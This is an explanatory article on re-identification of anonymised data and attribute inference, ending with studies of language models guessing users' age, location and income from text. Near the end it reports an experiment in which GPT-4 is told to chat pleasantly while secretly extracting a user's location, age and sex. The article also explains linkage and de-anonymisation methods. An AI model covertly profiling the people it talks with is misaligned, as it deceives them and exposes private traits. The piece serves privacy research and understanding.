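# Re-identification and Attribute Inference: From Anonymised Records to What AI Assistants Can Infer From Chats

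## How can a few ordinary facts identify a person?

Re-identification means finding out which named person a supposedly anonymous record or text belongs to. Attribute inference means estimating a trait that a person did not state, such as age, income or religion, from what else is known about them. Statisticians have worked on re-identification since at least the 1970s, because census offices, hospitals and companies want to share data about people without exposing anyone. Attribute inference is also old, but it has drawn new attention since large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, became able to do it from everyday writing. It is less clear whether the two harm people in the same way.

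Re-identification is better understood than attribute inference, and explaining it requires distinguishing three kinds of facts. An identifier points to a person by itself. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) gives the examples of a name with an address or a phone number, which would let a stranger contact the person directly. A quasi-identifier, such as a postcode or birth date, does not name a person but helps single them out when combined with other facts. A sensitive attribute, such as a diagnosis, is a trait a person may want to keep private. A linkage attack matches records without names to records with names through the facts they share.

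For a long time, people treated data as anonymous once the names were deleted. Sweeney calls such data "de-identified" rather than anonymous, because it still contains quasi-identifiers, which are facts that can identify a person when combined.

### The governor's hospital record

In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, held medical data on about 135,000 employees and their families, with nearly a hundred fields for each visit. The commission believed the data were anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. The records had no names, but they still included each patient's birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode).

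Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, paid twenty dollars for the voter registration list of Cambridge, as she recounts in *k-Anonymity* (2002). The list gave each voter's name, address, postcode, birth date and sex. William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts at the time, lived in Cambridge, and his medical records were in the commission's data. Six people on the voter list had his birth date. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three in his postcode. A medical record with that birth date, sex and postcode therefore matched only one name on the list, which linked Weld to the diagnoses, procedures and medications in the record. Hayes (2014) reports that Weld confirmed the records as his.

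### How many people are unique?

How well the method used on Weld works on other people depends on how many of them have a combination of the three facts that nobody else shares. Simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate of that number.

Take 365 birthdays, 78 possible years of birth and two sexes. That makes 56,940 combinations, or about 57,000. Now take a postcode with 25,000 residents and suppose that they fall evenly over the combinations. The chance that any one neighbour has a different combination from a given resident is 1 − 1/57,000. For the resident to be unique, all 24,999 neighbours have to differ:

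(1 − 1/57,000)^24,999 ≈ 0.64

About 64% of the residents, some 16,000 people, are therefore unique. Although there are more than twice as many combinations as people, over a third of residents share theirs with someone else, for the same reason that a room of 23 people has even odds of including two with the same birthday. In a postcode with 10,000 residents, the same calculation gives 84% unique.

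Sweeney's own estimate, from the 1990 census, is higher. She divided the population of every postcode into age bands and worked out how many combinations of birth date and sex each band allows. For ages 19 to 24, there are 365 × 2 × 6, or 4,380. If a band had no more residents than combinations, she counted all its residents as likely to be unique. Otherwise, she counted none of them. She classed 216 million of 248 million people, or 87%, as likely to be unique. The share fell to 53% when she used town instead of postcode, and to 18% when she used county.

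Sweeney's counting rule probably overstates how many people are unique. In a band with exactly as many people as combinations, she counted everyone as unique, although chance would leave only about 37% of them unique. She also missed the few unique people in bands with more people than combinations, so 87% is not a strict upper limit, but the first error is probably larger. The wording on the *How unique am I?* page of AboutMyInfo, a service Sweeney built, is now "at most 87 percent".

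Philippe Golle of the Palo Alto Research Center repeated the calculation with the 2000 census, which gives the number of men and women of each single year of age in each postcode area. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle (2006) assumed that birthdays were spread evenly over the year and calculated that 63.3% of people would share theirs with no one of the same sex and age in their postcode area. His figure for 1990 was 61%, so population changes do not explain the gap between his result and Sweeney's. Golle could not explain the gap because he lacked the details of her method, though he suspected that the coarser 1990 tables had something to do with it. The counting rule probably accounts for much of the difference.

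Both figures are high enough to worry a hospital. Golle also found that uniqueness depends heavily on knowing the exact day of birth. With only the month and year, 4.2% of Americans are unique. With only the year, 0.2% are, and the median person under 50 is in a group of about 200 people who share the same details. Age matters too, because students are concentrated in university towns while older people are more spread out. Golle suggests that a man willing to lie to stay anonymous could claim to be 21 and from Camp Pendleton, California, which would put him in a group with 4,099 others.

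### Naming the genome volunteers

The census figures measure how many people an attacker could single out with a perfect list of the population. Real lists are incomplete, and Sweeney, Abu and Winn (2013) tested some in *Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name*. The project puts volunteers' DNA and medical details online, each under a number instead of a name. The researchers copied all 1,130 public profiles and found birth date, sex and postcode in 579 of them. They looked these up on a public records website and in a data broker's sample of voter registrations, which they thought covered about 72% of voters. They also found that many volunteers had uploaded compressed DNA files, and that the name of the unzipped file often included the volunteer's name.

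The voter data yielded 130 names, the public records site 156 and the files 103. Allowing for overlaps, that came to 241 names, or 42% of the 579 profiles. The project's staff checked the list and found 84% of the names correct, or as many as 97% if nicknames count as matches, such as Jim for James. The voter data was the most accurate source, with 121 of its 130 names correct.

The 42% somewhat overstates what linkage achieved, because 74 of the names came only from the files. The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent, but without those 74, the three facts yield names for roughly three profiles in ten. Barth-Jones (2020) lists a figure of 28% from this test, with a question mark, beside the 87% and 63% from the census. Sweeney and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to people who had moved house and partly to their own incomplete voter data.

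The test also did not break any promise of anonymity. In a comment on Schneier's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), Madeleine Ball of the Personal Genome Project objected that the project describes itself as "non-anonymous" and that volunteers should know how identifiable they are.

### What a match proves

Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, thinks people have concluded far too much from the Weld story. A person can be the only match on a list without being the only match in the city. Barth-Jones (2015) complains that researchers confuse three things: being unique in a sample, being unique in the whole population, and being re-identifiable, which requires that someone can attach the right name to the record. Barth-Jones, El Emam and others (2015) raised the same objection to a study of credit card purchases, because a shopper who is unique among one bank's customers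 may match customers of other banks.

Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, examines Sweeney's use of the Cambridge voter list to identify Weld's medical record. The list included 54,805 of the city's roughly 99,435 residents. A man missing from it might have shared Weld's birth date and postcode, and if one did, the match had only a 50% chance of being right. Some 150 to 175 men of Weld's age lived in his postcode. From this, Barth-Jones calculates a 62 to 66% chance that Weld was the only one with his birthday, and so about a one in three chance that the voter list could have misled Sweeney.

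That looks too harsh, because Barth-Jones treats every man of 50 as a possible match for Weld, although the voter list had already ruled out the registered ones. By his own figures, about 35% of the city's voting-age residents were not on the list. If the same share holds for men of 50, about 61 of them were missing from it, and the chance that at least one shared Weld's birthday is about 15%.

Barth-Jones also calls the voter list "superfluous", and this point is harder to answer. Anyone with the commission's data could have found Weld's record from the news. He collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony on May 18, 1996. Local television showed the fall repeatedly, and newspapers reported which hospital he went to, what tests he had and that he left the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. But a stranger would not know that an ordinary state employee had been in hospital, or even that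 she was in the data.

In *No silver bullet*, Narayanan and Felten (2014) replied to a policy report that had taken up these arguments. They point out that Sweeney did not need a complete register because she was looking for one man and needed only his sex, birth date and postcode, which are easy to find for a governor. Staying off the voter list does not protect people if an attacker can learn the same facts elsewhere. When two people fit a record, the treatments in it will often show whose it is.

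Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, tried to measure how much doubt there is about whether a match is right. Their formula for the chance that a person is unique is the one from the postcode example, but with 1/57,000 replaced by the share of the population that has this person's exact combination of facts. A statistical model estimates that share from a small sample of records. For Weld, the model gives a 58% chance of being unique and a 77% chance that the match was right. The second number is higher because a guess between two candidates is still right half the time. If the medical records had also included his number of children, which was five, the chance that the match was right would have risen to 99.8%. With fifteen facts of this kind, 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be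 unique. Gaps in the lists therefore protect people mostly when the record contains very few facts.

Some of the disagreement is about who the attacker is. Barth-Jones imagines a stranger who wants to put names to as many records as possible, and his doubts about that attacker's chances are fair. Narayanan and Felten worry about a rival, an ex-husband or a nosy neighbour who wants one person's record and will use whatever they know. Barth-Jones's best argument also partly supports their position, because if a newspaper story was enough to find Weld's record, then the date of admission and the diagnosis were quasi-identifiers too.

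### Hiding in a group of k

Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity, which requires at least k people to share each combination of quasi-identifiers that appears in a release. The data holder meets this requirement by making values coarser or leaving them out. These seven rows, which follow her examples, satisfy the rule for k = 2. The holder keeps the exact birth dates and postcodes and publishes only the coarser versions.

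| Race | Sex | Birth date held | Birth date released | Postcode held | Postcode released | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | m | 20 Sept 1965 | 1965 | 02141 | 0214* | short of breath |
| Black | m | 14 Feb 1965 | 1965 | 02141 | 0214* | chest pain |
| Black | f | 23 Oct 1965 | 1965 | 02138 | 0213* | hypertension |
| Black | f | 24 Aug 1965 | 1965 | 02138 | 0213* | hypertension |
| White | m | 23 Oct 1964 | 1964 | 02138 | 0213* | chest pain |
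| White | m | 13 Aug 1964 | 1964 | 02139 | 0213* | obesity |
| White | m | 5 May 1964 | 1964 | 02139 | 0213* | short of breath |

In the original data, someone who knew that a black man in postcode 02141 was born on February 14, 1965 could find his row and learn that he had chest pain. In the released version, two rows match him, and the other quasi-identifiers don't distinguish them. The white men form a group of three, which is allowed because k is the minimum group size. Even with a perfect voter list, an attacker linking on these four facts can't narrow the search to fewer than two rows.

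The rule still leaves gaps. Both of the women have hypertension, so an attacker who knows that a certain woman is in the table learns her diagnosis without finding out which row is hers. Sweeney describes how a second release can undo the first. Two versions of a table may each satisfy the rule, but an attacker can still join them through the medical column and recover the detail that each had hidden. The data holder also has to know in advance which facts an attacker could find elsewhere, which Sweeney states as an assumption. Barth-Jones instead objects that coarsening distorts the data and can spoil a statistical analysis without the analyst noticing.

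American health regulators, who knew of Sweeney's work, also chose to make data coarser. Under the "Safe Harbor" provision of the HIPAA privacy rule, in force since 2003, a hospital that wants to treat its data as de-identified may give only the year of birth and, as a rule, the first three digits of the postcode. Weld would then have shared his details with 7,299 other people. Barth-Jones cites 2007 testimony by Sweeney that the rule leaves 0.04% of Americans identifiable by year of birth, sex and three-digit postcode, and a government test in which a team with access to commercial data correctly matched two patients out of about 15,000. On this view, the famous attacks tell us little about the risks of carefully de-identified data. Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* describes the Weld data and the genome profiles as "barely or very poorly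 de-identified", which seems right.

But percentages like these depend on what the analyst assumes the attacker knows. Narayanan and Felten give the example of a contest to predict hospital stays, for which the organisers released insurance claims with some details made less precise. The team that prepared the data estimated a 0.84% chance of re-identifying a person. Narayanan assumed instead that the attacker knew the year of each visit, and estimated a chance of up to 12.5%.

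### When any detail will do

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 of its subscribers, with the date of each rating, and offered a million dollars for a better way to predict which films people would like. The data contained no names and none of the usual quasi-identifiers, such as birth dates or postcodes.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much an attacker would have to know about a subscriber's viewing to find that subscriber's record. The attacker starts with a handful of films and their approximate ratings and dates. The algorithm gives each record points for every one of those films it contains, and more points if the rating and date are close to the attacker's. Obscure films count for more than popular ones because fewer people have rated them. The algorithm reports a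 match only if the best score exceeds the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores.

An attacker who knew only a few of a subscriber's film ratings could often single out that person's record in the Netflix data. Eight ratings with their dates were enough for 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings were enough for 68% of records if the dates were right to within three days. Without any dates, an attacker who was right about six films out of eight could single out 84% of subscribers, provided that the films were outside the 500 most popular. The researchers simulated the attacker's knowledge by taking ratings from the Netflix data and adding errors, so they always knew which record was the right one.

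Narayanan and Shmatikov tested for the problem Barth-Jones raises about incomplete lists, which would be expected here because Netflix had published only about an eighth of its subscribers' records. They deleted the target's record and ran the search again, and with high probability the algorithm reported no match instead of returning the wrong person. It can do this because most subscribers have nobody in the data who resembles them even loosely. Hardly anyone shares two hundred films with another person, while sharing a birth date and a postcode is common enough.

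A few ordinary facts can identify a person because few people share the same combination of them, which is also why k-anonymity fails on data like Netflix's ratings. To make every subscriber's record match someone else's, Netflix would have had to blur the ratings until they were useless for the contest. It also could not have listed the quasi-identifiers in advance, because they differ for each person and any film a subscriber mentions to a colleague becomes one. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore drop the fixed division between quasi-identifiers and sensitive attributes. They treat anything an attacker knows about a person as identifying, and anything the person would mind revealing as sensitive. The same applies to purchases and browsing histories, and language models now make a similar kind of matching possible on ordinary writing.

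Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the attack using ratings from the Internet Movie Database, a public website where people rate films, often under their own names. The site's terms of service limited them to a few dozen users. Two of these users each matched a Netflix record, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate. Critics later described this as a success rate of two in 480,189, which is wrong because the researchers had tried only a few dozen people. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but leads that large are unlikely to be coincidence. For one of the two users, the researchers used his private Netflix ratings of *Fahrenheit 9/11* and *Jesus of Nazareth* to guess his politics and religion, which they could not have worked out from what he had posted in public.

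## When does a guess about someone count as a privacy breach?

Narayanan and Shmatikov had to find a man's Netflix record before they could guess his politics and religion. But an attacker can sometimes learn a trait without knowing which record is the person's, as with the two women in the k-anonymous table who both had hypertension. A larger k does not always prevent this. If Bob is one of five men with the same quasi-identifiers and all five have cancer, a neighbour who knows his age and address learns his diagnosis.

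*t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) defines attribute disclosure as occurring when a data release lets an observer infer a person's traits more accurately than before, even if the person is not re-identified.

Groups like Bob's, in which everyone has the same diagnosis, turn up by chance. In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues imagine a table of 60,000 people in groups of five, with three possible diagnoses. If the diagnoses are equally common and unrelated to the quasi-identifiers, the chance that the other four members of a group match the first is (1/3)^4, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would then have a single diagnosis, exposing about 740 people. Real tables tend to have fewer groups, as the paper notes, but real diagnoses are also less evenly spread, which makes uniform groups more likely.

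Medical records can reveal something about a patient even when the diagnoses are not identical. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe an observer who knows that a neighbour went to an urgent care centre on a certain day. If the centre's records for that day list only a few complaints, the observer learns that the neighbour has one of them.

### Mixing the diagnoses

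Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed a stricter rule called ℓ-diversity. Every group that shares the same quasi-identifiers must contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. The loosest reading is that it needs ℓ different values, but then a group with four cancers and one case of flu would pass for ℓ = 2. A tighter version uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a group is spread over its values. If p is the share of the group with each value, the rule is:

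−Σ p log p ≥ log ℓ

When ℓ values are equally common, the left side is exactly log ℓ. It is lower when some of the values are more common than others. For example, if one patient in a group of four has heart disease, one has a viral infection and two have cancer, the group has three diagnoses but the left side is only about log 2.8.

The rule also gives some protection against attackers who know things that are not in the table. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has a Japanese pen friend, Umeko, whose group contains two heart patients and two people with a viral infection. Alice knows that heart disease is rare among Japanese people, so she concludes that Umeko has the virus. Under ℓ-diversity, Alice would need ℓ − 1 such pieces of knowledge to be sure. In a version of the table with ℓ = 3, Umeko's group has one heart patient, one viral infection and two cancers. Ruling out heart disease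 would no longer tell Alice that Umeko has the virus, but it would make cancer look twice as likely, so the protection comes partly from suggesting a more serious illness than the one Umeko has.

Li and colleagues object that ℓ-diversity ignores what the values mean and how common they are. Suppose that 1% of the people in a table tested positive for a virus. A group that is half positive and half negative has the maximum diversity for two values, yet everyone in it looks 50% likely to be infected. A group with 49 positives and one negative counts as just as diverse as one with 49 negatives and one positive, although its members look far more likely to be infected. A group with three different stomach diseases can also count as diverse while revealing that everyone in it has a stomach disease, and three different low salaries still reveal that everyone is poorly paid. The rule also forbids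 a group in which everyone tested negative, even though hardly anyone would mind being in it.

Their alternative, t-closeness, requires the distribution of the sensitive attribute in each group to be within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. If each distribution is pictured as a heap of earth, the distance is the least work it takes to turn one heap into the other. Moving earth from a salary of 3,000 to one of 11,000 takes more work than moving it to 4,000, so a group of low earners counts as far from the whole table even if their salaries all differ. They admit that the measure has a flaw. It counts a rise in the infection rate from 1% to 11% the same as a rise from 40% to 50%, although the first makes a person look eleven times as likely to be infected.

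The reasoning behind t-closeness is more useful than the measure. Li and colleagues compare what an observer believes about a person before seeing any data, after seeing the totals for the whole table, and after finding the person's group. They limit only the second change in belief, which concerns the person. They allow the first because it concerns the population and is the reason for publishing data.

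This makes the data much less useful to medical researchers, who want it for the correlations it contains. If the table recorded who smokes and the hospital used that column to form the groups, every group of smokers would need roughly the same cancer rate as everybody else. Nobody could use the table to find out that smoking causes cancer. Li and colleagues accept this loss because they think an observer who sees such correlations too clearly has already learned too much about individuals.

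### The smoker and the insurer

Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, takes the researcher's side. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (2011), she tells a parable about a smoker named Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premium goes up. This would happen whether or not her data were in the study, so Dwork concludes that the finding harmed her, not taking part. The finding also helps Mary, because she joins a programme to stop smoking. Dwork and Roth say that such a study has not "leaked" the smoker's information. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what is published, rests on this view. It guarantees that taking part will make almost no difference to a person, but guarantees nothing about what the study will find.

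A broader promise, that no publication will ever help anyone learn anything about a person, would be impossible to keep. Dwork and Naor (2010) imagine someone who knows only that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Publishing the average height of Lithuanian women would reveal Gross's height to that person, even if she is not in the data. Keeping the promise would therefore mean not publishing average heights.

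Many privacy researchers therefore call inference from population patterns "science" and do not count it as a breach. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) attributes this position to Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, and cites a reply by Graham Cormode. Cormode argues that if a population pattern lets someone guess more accurately about a person, the guess is a privacy risk whether or not that person was in the data. Jayaraman and Evans think the "science" defence works only when the attacker already knows the pattern. A hospital or a company may hold data on a population that nobody else has studied, and a model trained on it can give outsiders a pattern they could not have found themselves. Staying out of the data does not protect a person from this, and a correct guess does the same harm wherever the pattern came from.

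Both sides can be right, because Dwork asks whether a person should worry about taking part in a study, while the critics ask whether anyone should worry about the study's results being available.

The parable also leaves open how the insurer knows that Mary smokes. Dwork and Roth say only that premiums may rise "if the insurer knows he smokes". The insurer might have obtained her hospital record, which nobody in this debate would call science. It might have looked up how many people of her age smoke in her town and assumed that she is typical, which uses only a population pattern. Or it might have read messages in which she mentions a lighter and a bad cough, and inferred that she smokes.

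Inferring something about a person from their messages takes both a general pattern and the messages themselves. The link between lighters and smoking would hold without Mary's data, but without her message about the lighter, the insurer would have only the smoking rate for her town. Dwork's argument justifies the work of researchers who discover such patterns, but it does not obviously extend to someone who applies them to Mary's messages.

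### What Facebook Likes give away

An early large test of this kind of inference used Facebook Likes, which users click to show that they approve of a page, a band or a joke. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) collected the Likes and profiles of 58,466 American volunteers, and survey answers and test results for some of them. They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, then reduced each row to at most 100 numbers based on which Likes tend to go together. For each trait, they fitted a regression on nine tenths of the users and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating both steps until every user had been in a test group.

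The model scored 95% at telling African Americans from white Americans, 93% for men and women, 88% for gay and straight men, and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. It scored 60% at telling whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21. The scores for smoking, drinking, drug use and relationship status were between 65% and 73%, so an insurer would have had some success guessing these things about Mary.

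Few of these predictions came from obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had Liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular and only mildly informative Likes such as Britney Spears. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence. A user who avoided every obvious page could still reveal the trait through a few dozen harmless ones, and could not know which ones. The result for gay men may not hold for those who hide their orientation, because the study took sexual orientation from a profile field that users filled in themselves, and men who hide it may Like different things.

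A result of 88% means that if someone picks one gay man and one straight man at random, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It does not mean that the model was right about 88% of men. In practice, an attacker has no such pairs, only a group in which most men are straight. Kosinski and colleagues labelled 4.3% of the men in their sample as gay.

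### Better than guessing

In an invented example, an attacker picks out the 71 men with the highest scores from a group of 1,000 that includes 43 gay men, and 22 of those 71 are gay. These counts fit a model with an overall score of 88% if the scores it gives individual men form bell curves of the same width for gay men and for the others.

Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, here 22 out of 71, or 31%. Recall is the share of all true cases that the attacker finds, here 22 out of 43, or 51%. F1 combines the two into one number that is high only when both are high:

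F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 39%

The table compares this attacker with three who know nothing about the individual men.

| Attacker's method | Men picked | Correct picks | Precision | Recall | F1 | Men classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick nobody | 0 | 0 | none | 0% | 0% | 95.7% |
| Pick everybody | 1,000 | 43 | 4.3% | 100% | 8% | 4.3% |
| Pick 71 at random | 71 | 3 | 4% | 7% | 5% | 89.2% |
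| Pick the 71 highest scores | 71 | 22 | 31% | 51% | 39% | 93.0% |

The model does worse on the measure in the last column than simply assuming that every man is straight, but its precision is about seven times better than chance. Even so, it is wrong about more than two thirds of the men it picks out, and a false guess of this kind can also hurt someone.

The population baseline is how well an attacker can do from general statistics alone, without the person's own record or text. Here it is a precision of 4.3%, because only the overall rate is available. Usually more is available, and a fair baseline has to use it. Francis (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, gives the example of an attack that uses an anonymised table to guess the sex of construction workers and is right 98% of the time. This would look like a serious breach against a baseline of 50%,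 but 98% of construction workers are men, so the attack adds nothing to what their occupation already reveals. Francis therefore removes the target from the original data, uses the best available method to predict the trait from everyone else's records, and counts as a privacy loss only the attack's improvement over that prediction.

Researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from weak baselines before. In 2014 Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a model that doctors could use to set doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and reported that the model exposed private information about patients. Their attack beat a guess based on overall frequencies by 22%. Francis points out that they also tested it on patients whose data wasn't used to train the model, and that it did only 3% better on the training patients. In 2021 John Abowd of the US Census Bureau argued in a court case that the published 2010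 census tables let an attacker infer people's race and ethnicity. Francis showed the following year that guessing that everyone belonged to their census block's majority group worked better.

The census dispute also shows why precision has to be reported with recall. When the bureau repeated its analysis without people in their block's majority, it could still infer race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population, or about 900,000 people. An average over everyone would hide that result.

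### Attacks on trained models

Whether an attack beats the baseline matters a lot for machine learning, because companies often release models trained on records they would never publish. In an attribute inference attack on such a model, the attacker knows most of a person's record and uses the model to infer the missing value. Since the 1970s, survey statisticians have used imputation, which fills in missing values from the rest of a record without such a model. Jayaraman and Evans asked whether the attacks do any better than imputation.

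The researchers trained small neural networks on 50,000 records each. One used Texas hospital records to predict a patient's surgical procedure, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $90,000 a year. The attacker then got 10,000 of the training records with one value missing and had to name the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic, in the hospital data, or Asian, in the census data. The attacker also had complete records for a sample of other people, and the researchers varied the size of that sample. These are the precision figures for the hospital data, where 28% of patients were Hispanic.

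| What the attacker uses | 5,000 sample records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation and the model's answers | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Imputation and the model's internals | 64% | 51% | 50% |

Used without imputation, the model's answers gave a precision of 28%, the same as picking patients at random. The researchers also tested attacks from earlier papers, and in most settings three of them filled in the right value less often than always guessing the most common value would have.

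An attacker who could look inside the network did better. Jayaraman and Evans found the ten artificial neurons whose activity rose most for Hispanic patients and used them as a detector. With 5,000 sample records, this added no clear benefit to imputation, but with 50 it doubled the precision. The pattern was stronger in the census data, where imputation reached 25% precision and the neurons alone reached 82% with 500 sample records.

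The model did reveal something, so the researchers checked whether it came from the patients' own records. They removed from the training data the roughly 39 Hispanic patients whom the neurons exposed and imputation missed, then trained the network again. The retrained network still exposed about 23 of them. On networks trained with differential privacy, the attack worked about as well on people outside the training data as on people in it. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the networks had revealed a pattern in the population, which an attacker with enough data could have found without the networks. They still count this as a privacy risk where the pattern is not public. Their networks were small and their tables had about a dozen columns, so the result may not hold for large language models, which can memorise passages of their training text.

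### What the person's own data adds

Whether a guess about someone comes from hospital tables, Likes or chat logs, the test is how much the person's own data improves on a guess from general statistics. A researcher can measure this by comparing, for the same people, how accurate guesses are with each person's record or text and how accurate the best guesses are without it. The difference measures how much the data revealed, though not how much harm followed. Mary's taking part in the study revealed almost nothing about her, because the result would have been the same without her, but her messages might reveal a great deal.

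*Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) made nearly this comparison for income. In a sample of 2,623 Americans, Likes and status updates alone predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43, accounting for about 18% of the differences between people. Facebook data explained another 6 to 16% of the differences for an observer who already knew a range of social and demographic facts about each person. How much the data reveals therefore depends on what the observer already knew, and a company that has a customer's age and address on file learns less from her posts than a stranger would.

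## How does a language model read age, income or race from ordinary text?

Language models learn to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and in doing so they pick up a huge number of general patterns. The next word depends partly on who is writing. For example, a person who writes "mum" is more likely to go on to mention pounds than dollars, so learning this link improves the model's predictions. Nobody has to train it separately to guess where people live or how old they are.

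Some of the most useful clues are local. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit comment about getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, guessed that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers at some junctions turn right from the left-hand lane. Other clues come from dialect or life stage. Ending a sentence with "leh" suggests that the writer is from Singapore, and someone who remembers watching the moon landing in first grade would have been about 60 in 2023. A Swiss student who had to do "RS" before university is probably a man, because RS is the army's recruit school and is compulsory only for men.

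Mentions of part-time work, rent, university deadlines and budgeting look harmless one at a time, but together they can reveal a person's age, income and occupation (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026, *GraphProfiler*).

### One message, clue by clue

Suppose a chatbot receives this invented message in August:

> its nearly midnight and ive got placement on the ward at 7, can you help me write to my landlord? hes put my room up to £650 and my student loan doesnt come in till september. mum says to mention the mould. also what can i make with miso paste and half a cabbage

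The pound sign, "mum" and the spelling of "mould" point to Britain. The chatbot's provider also knows when the message arrived. If that was 22:50 in universal time, the user's clock is an hour ahead, as British clocks are in summer. A room for £650 would be cheap in London, so another city is somewhat more likely. The ward placement suggests a student of nursing, midwifery or medicine. The missing apostrophes probably mean only that the user was typing quickly.

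Some invented numbers show how clues to age combine. Suppose that 30% of British users who ask for help with a landlord are aged 18 to 24, 40% are 25 to 34 and 30% are older. Suppose also that 20% of the youngest group, 2% of the middle group and 0.5% of the oldest would mention waiting for a student loan, and that 10%, 4% and 1% respectively would mention their mother's advice. The estimates below come from multiplying each group's share by these chances and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

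| Age | Before any clue | With the loan | With the loan and the mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 30% | 86% | 95% |
| 25–34 | 40% | 12% | 5% |
| 35 and over | 30% | 2% | 0.2% |

The last column slightly overstates the certainty of the guess because it treats the two clues as independent. If students of any age are more likely to ask their mothers about rent, the second clue partly repeats the first. A good guess has to weigh the clues in roughly this way, but a language model does not do this sum as written, and researchers only partly understand what it does instead.

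A clue is evidence of a trait to the extent that people with the trait write it more often than people without it. A guesser who gives it more weight than that is relying on a stereotype. Suppose that 10% of British students have an Asian background and that they mention miso paste twice as often as other students. A mention of miso then raises the odds that a student is Asian from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%, so a guess of "Asian" would still usually be wrong. Twice as often is a generous assumption, since most British Asians have roots in South Asia, where miso is not a traditional food.

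The user's sex is less certain. Most nursing students in Britain are women, so "woman" is a reasonable first guess, though it will be wrong for the men on the course. Guessing "woman" because the user cooks and worries about mould would be much harder to justify.

A careful guesser would therefore rank 18 to 24 first for age and nursing first for occupation, followed by midwifery and medicine. It would guess that income is low, though the message contains nothing about the family's wealth, and its guess about race would be no better than the population baseline.

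### The first large test

Staab and colleagues ran the first large study of how well language models guess personal attributes from text. They sampled 520 Reddit users, who had written 5,814 comments between 2012 and early 2016. The comments came from 381 forums that the researchers expected to reveal personal details, such as forums for particular cities, professions or new parents. Two of the researchers read the profiles and labelled as many of eight attributes as they could, rating how certain they were of each label and how hard it had been to work out. The main results use the 1,066 labels they rated at least "quite certain".

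The prompt described the model as an expert investigator in online profiling and presented the task as a guessing game. The model received a user's dated comments and had to reason step by step about both their content and language, and give three guesses for each attribute, best first. An age guess counted as correct if it was within five years of the true age.

GPT-4 did best of the nine models. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. The second figure is inflated because sex had only two options and relationship status only four. Meta's smallest Llama 2 model got 51% of its first guesses right and the largest got 66%, so more capable models will probably do better.

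| Attribute | Users with a label, out of 520 | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 98% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 93% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 92% |
| Location | 232 | 86% |
| Age | 120 | 78% |
| Occupation | 74 | 72% |
| Education | 115 | 68% |
| Income | 40 | 63% |

The two researchers spent 112 hours on the labelling, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed the same profiles, eight at a time, in 27.5 minutes for about $20. That is roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper, and prices have fallen since. An attacker can now profile a whole forum rather than just a few people.

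A chatbot can also ask questions that draw out clues missing from the user's text. Staab and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to chat pleasantly while secretly trying to work out the user's location, age and sex. For ethical reasons, a second copy of GPT-4 played the users and was told not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the first guess was right 60% of the time for location, 50% for age and 68% for sex. The result for sex is not far above the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, and a model playing a person may drop different hints from a real person.

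### Who wrote the answer key?

The study scored GPT-4's guesses against the researchers' own guesses, so it cannot show that GPT-4 guesses as accurately as a person does. This scoring method also tends to inflate the scores.

A trait has a label only if a reader could find it in the text. At eight traits each, the 520 users have 4,160 traits, and the 1,066 labels cover about a quarter of them. GPT-4 was right about 85.5% of the labelled traits, or 22% of all the traits. Nobody knows how it would have done on the rest, which two people with a search engine could not work out. For example, 480 of the 520 users have no income label.

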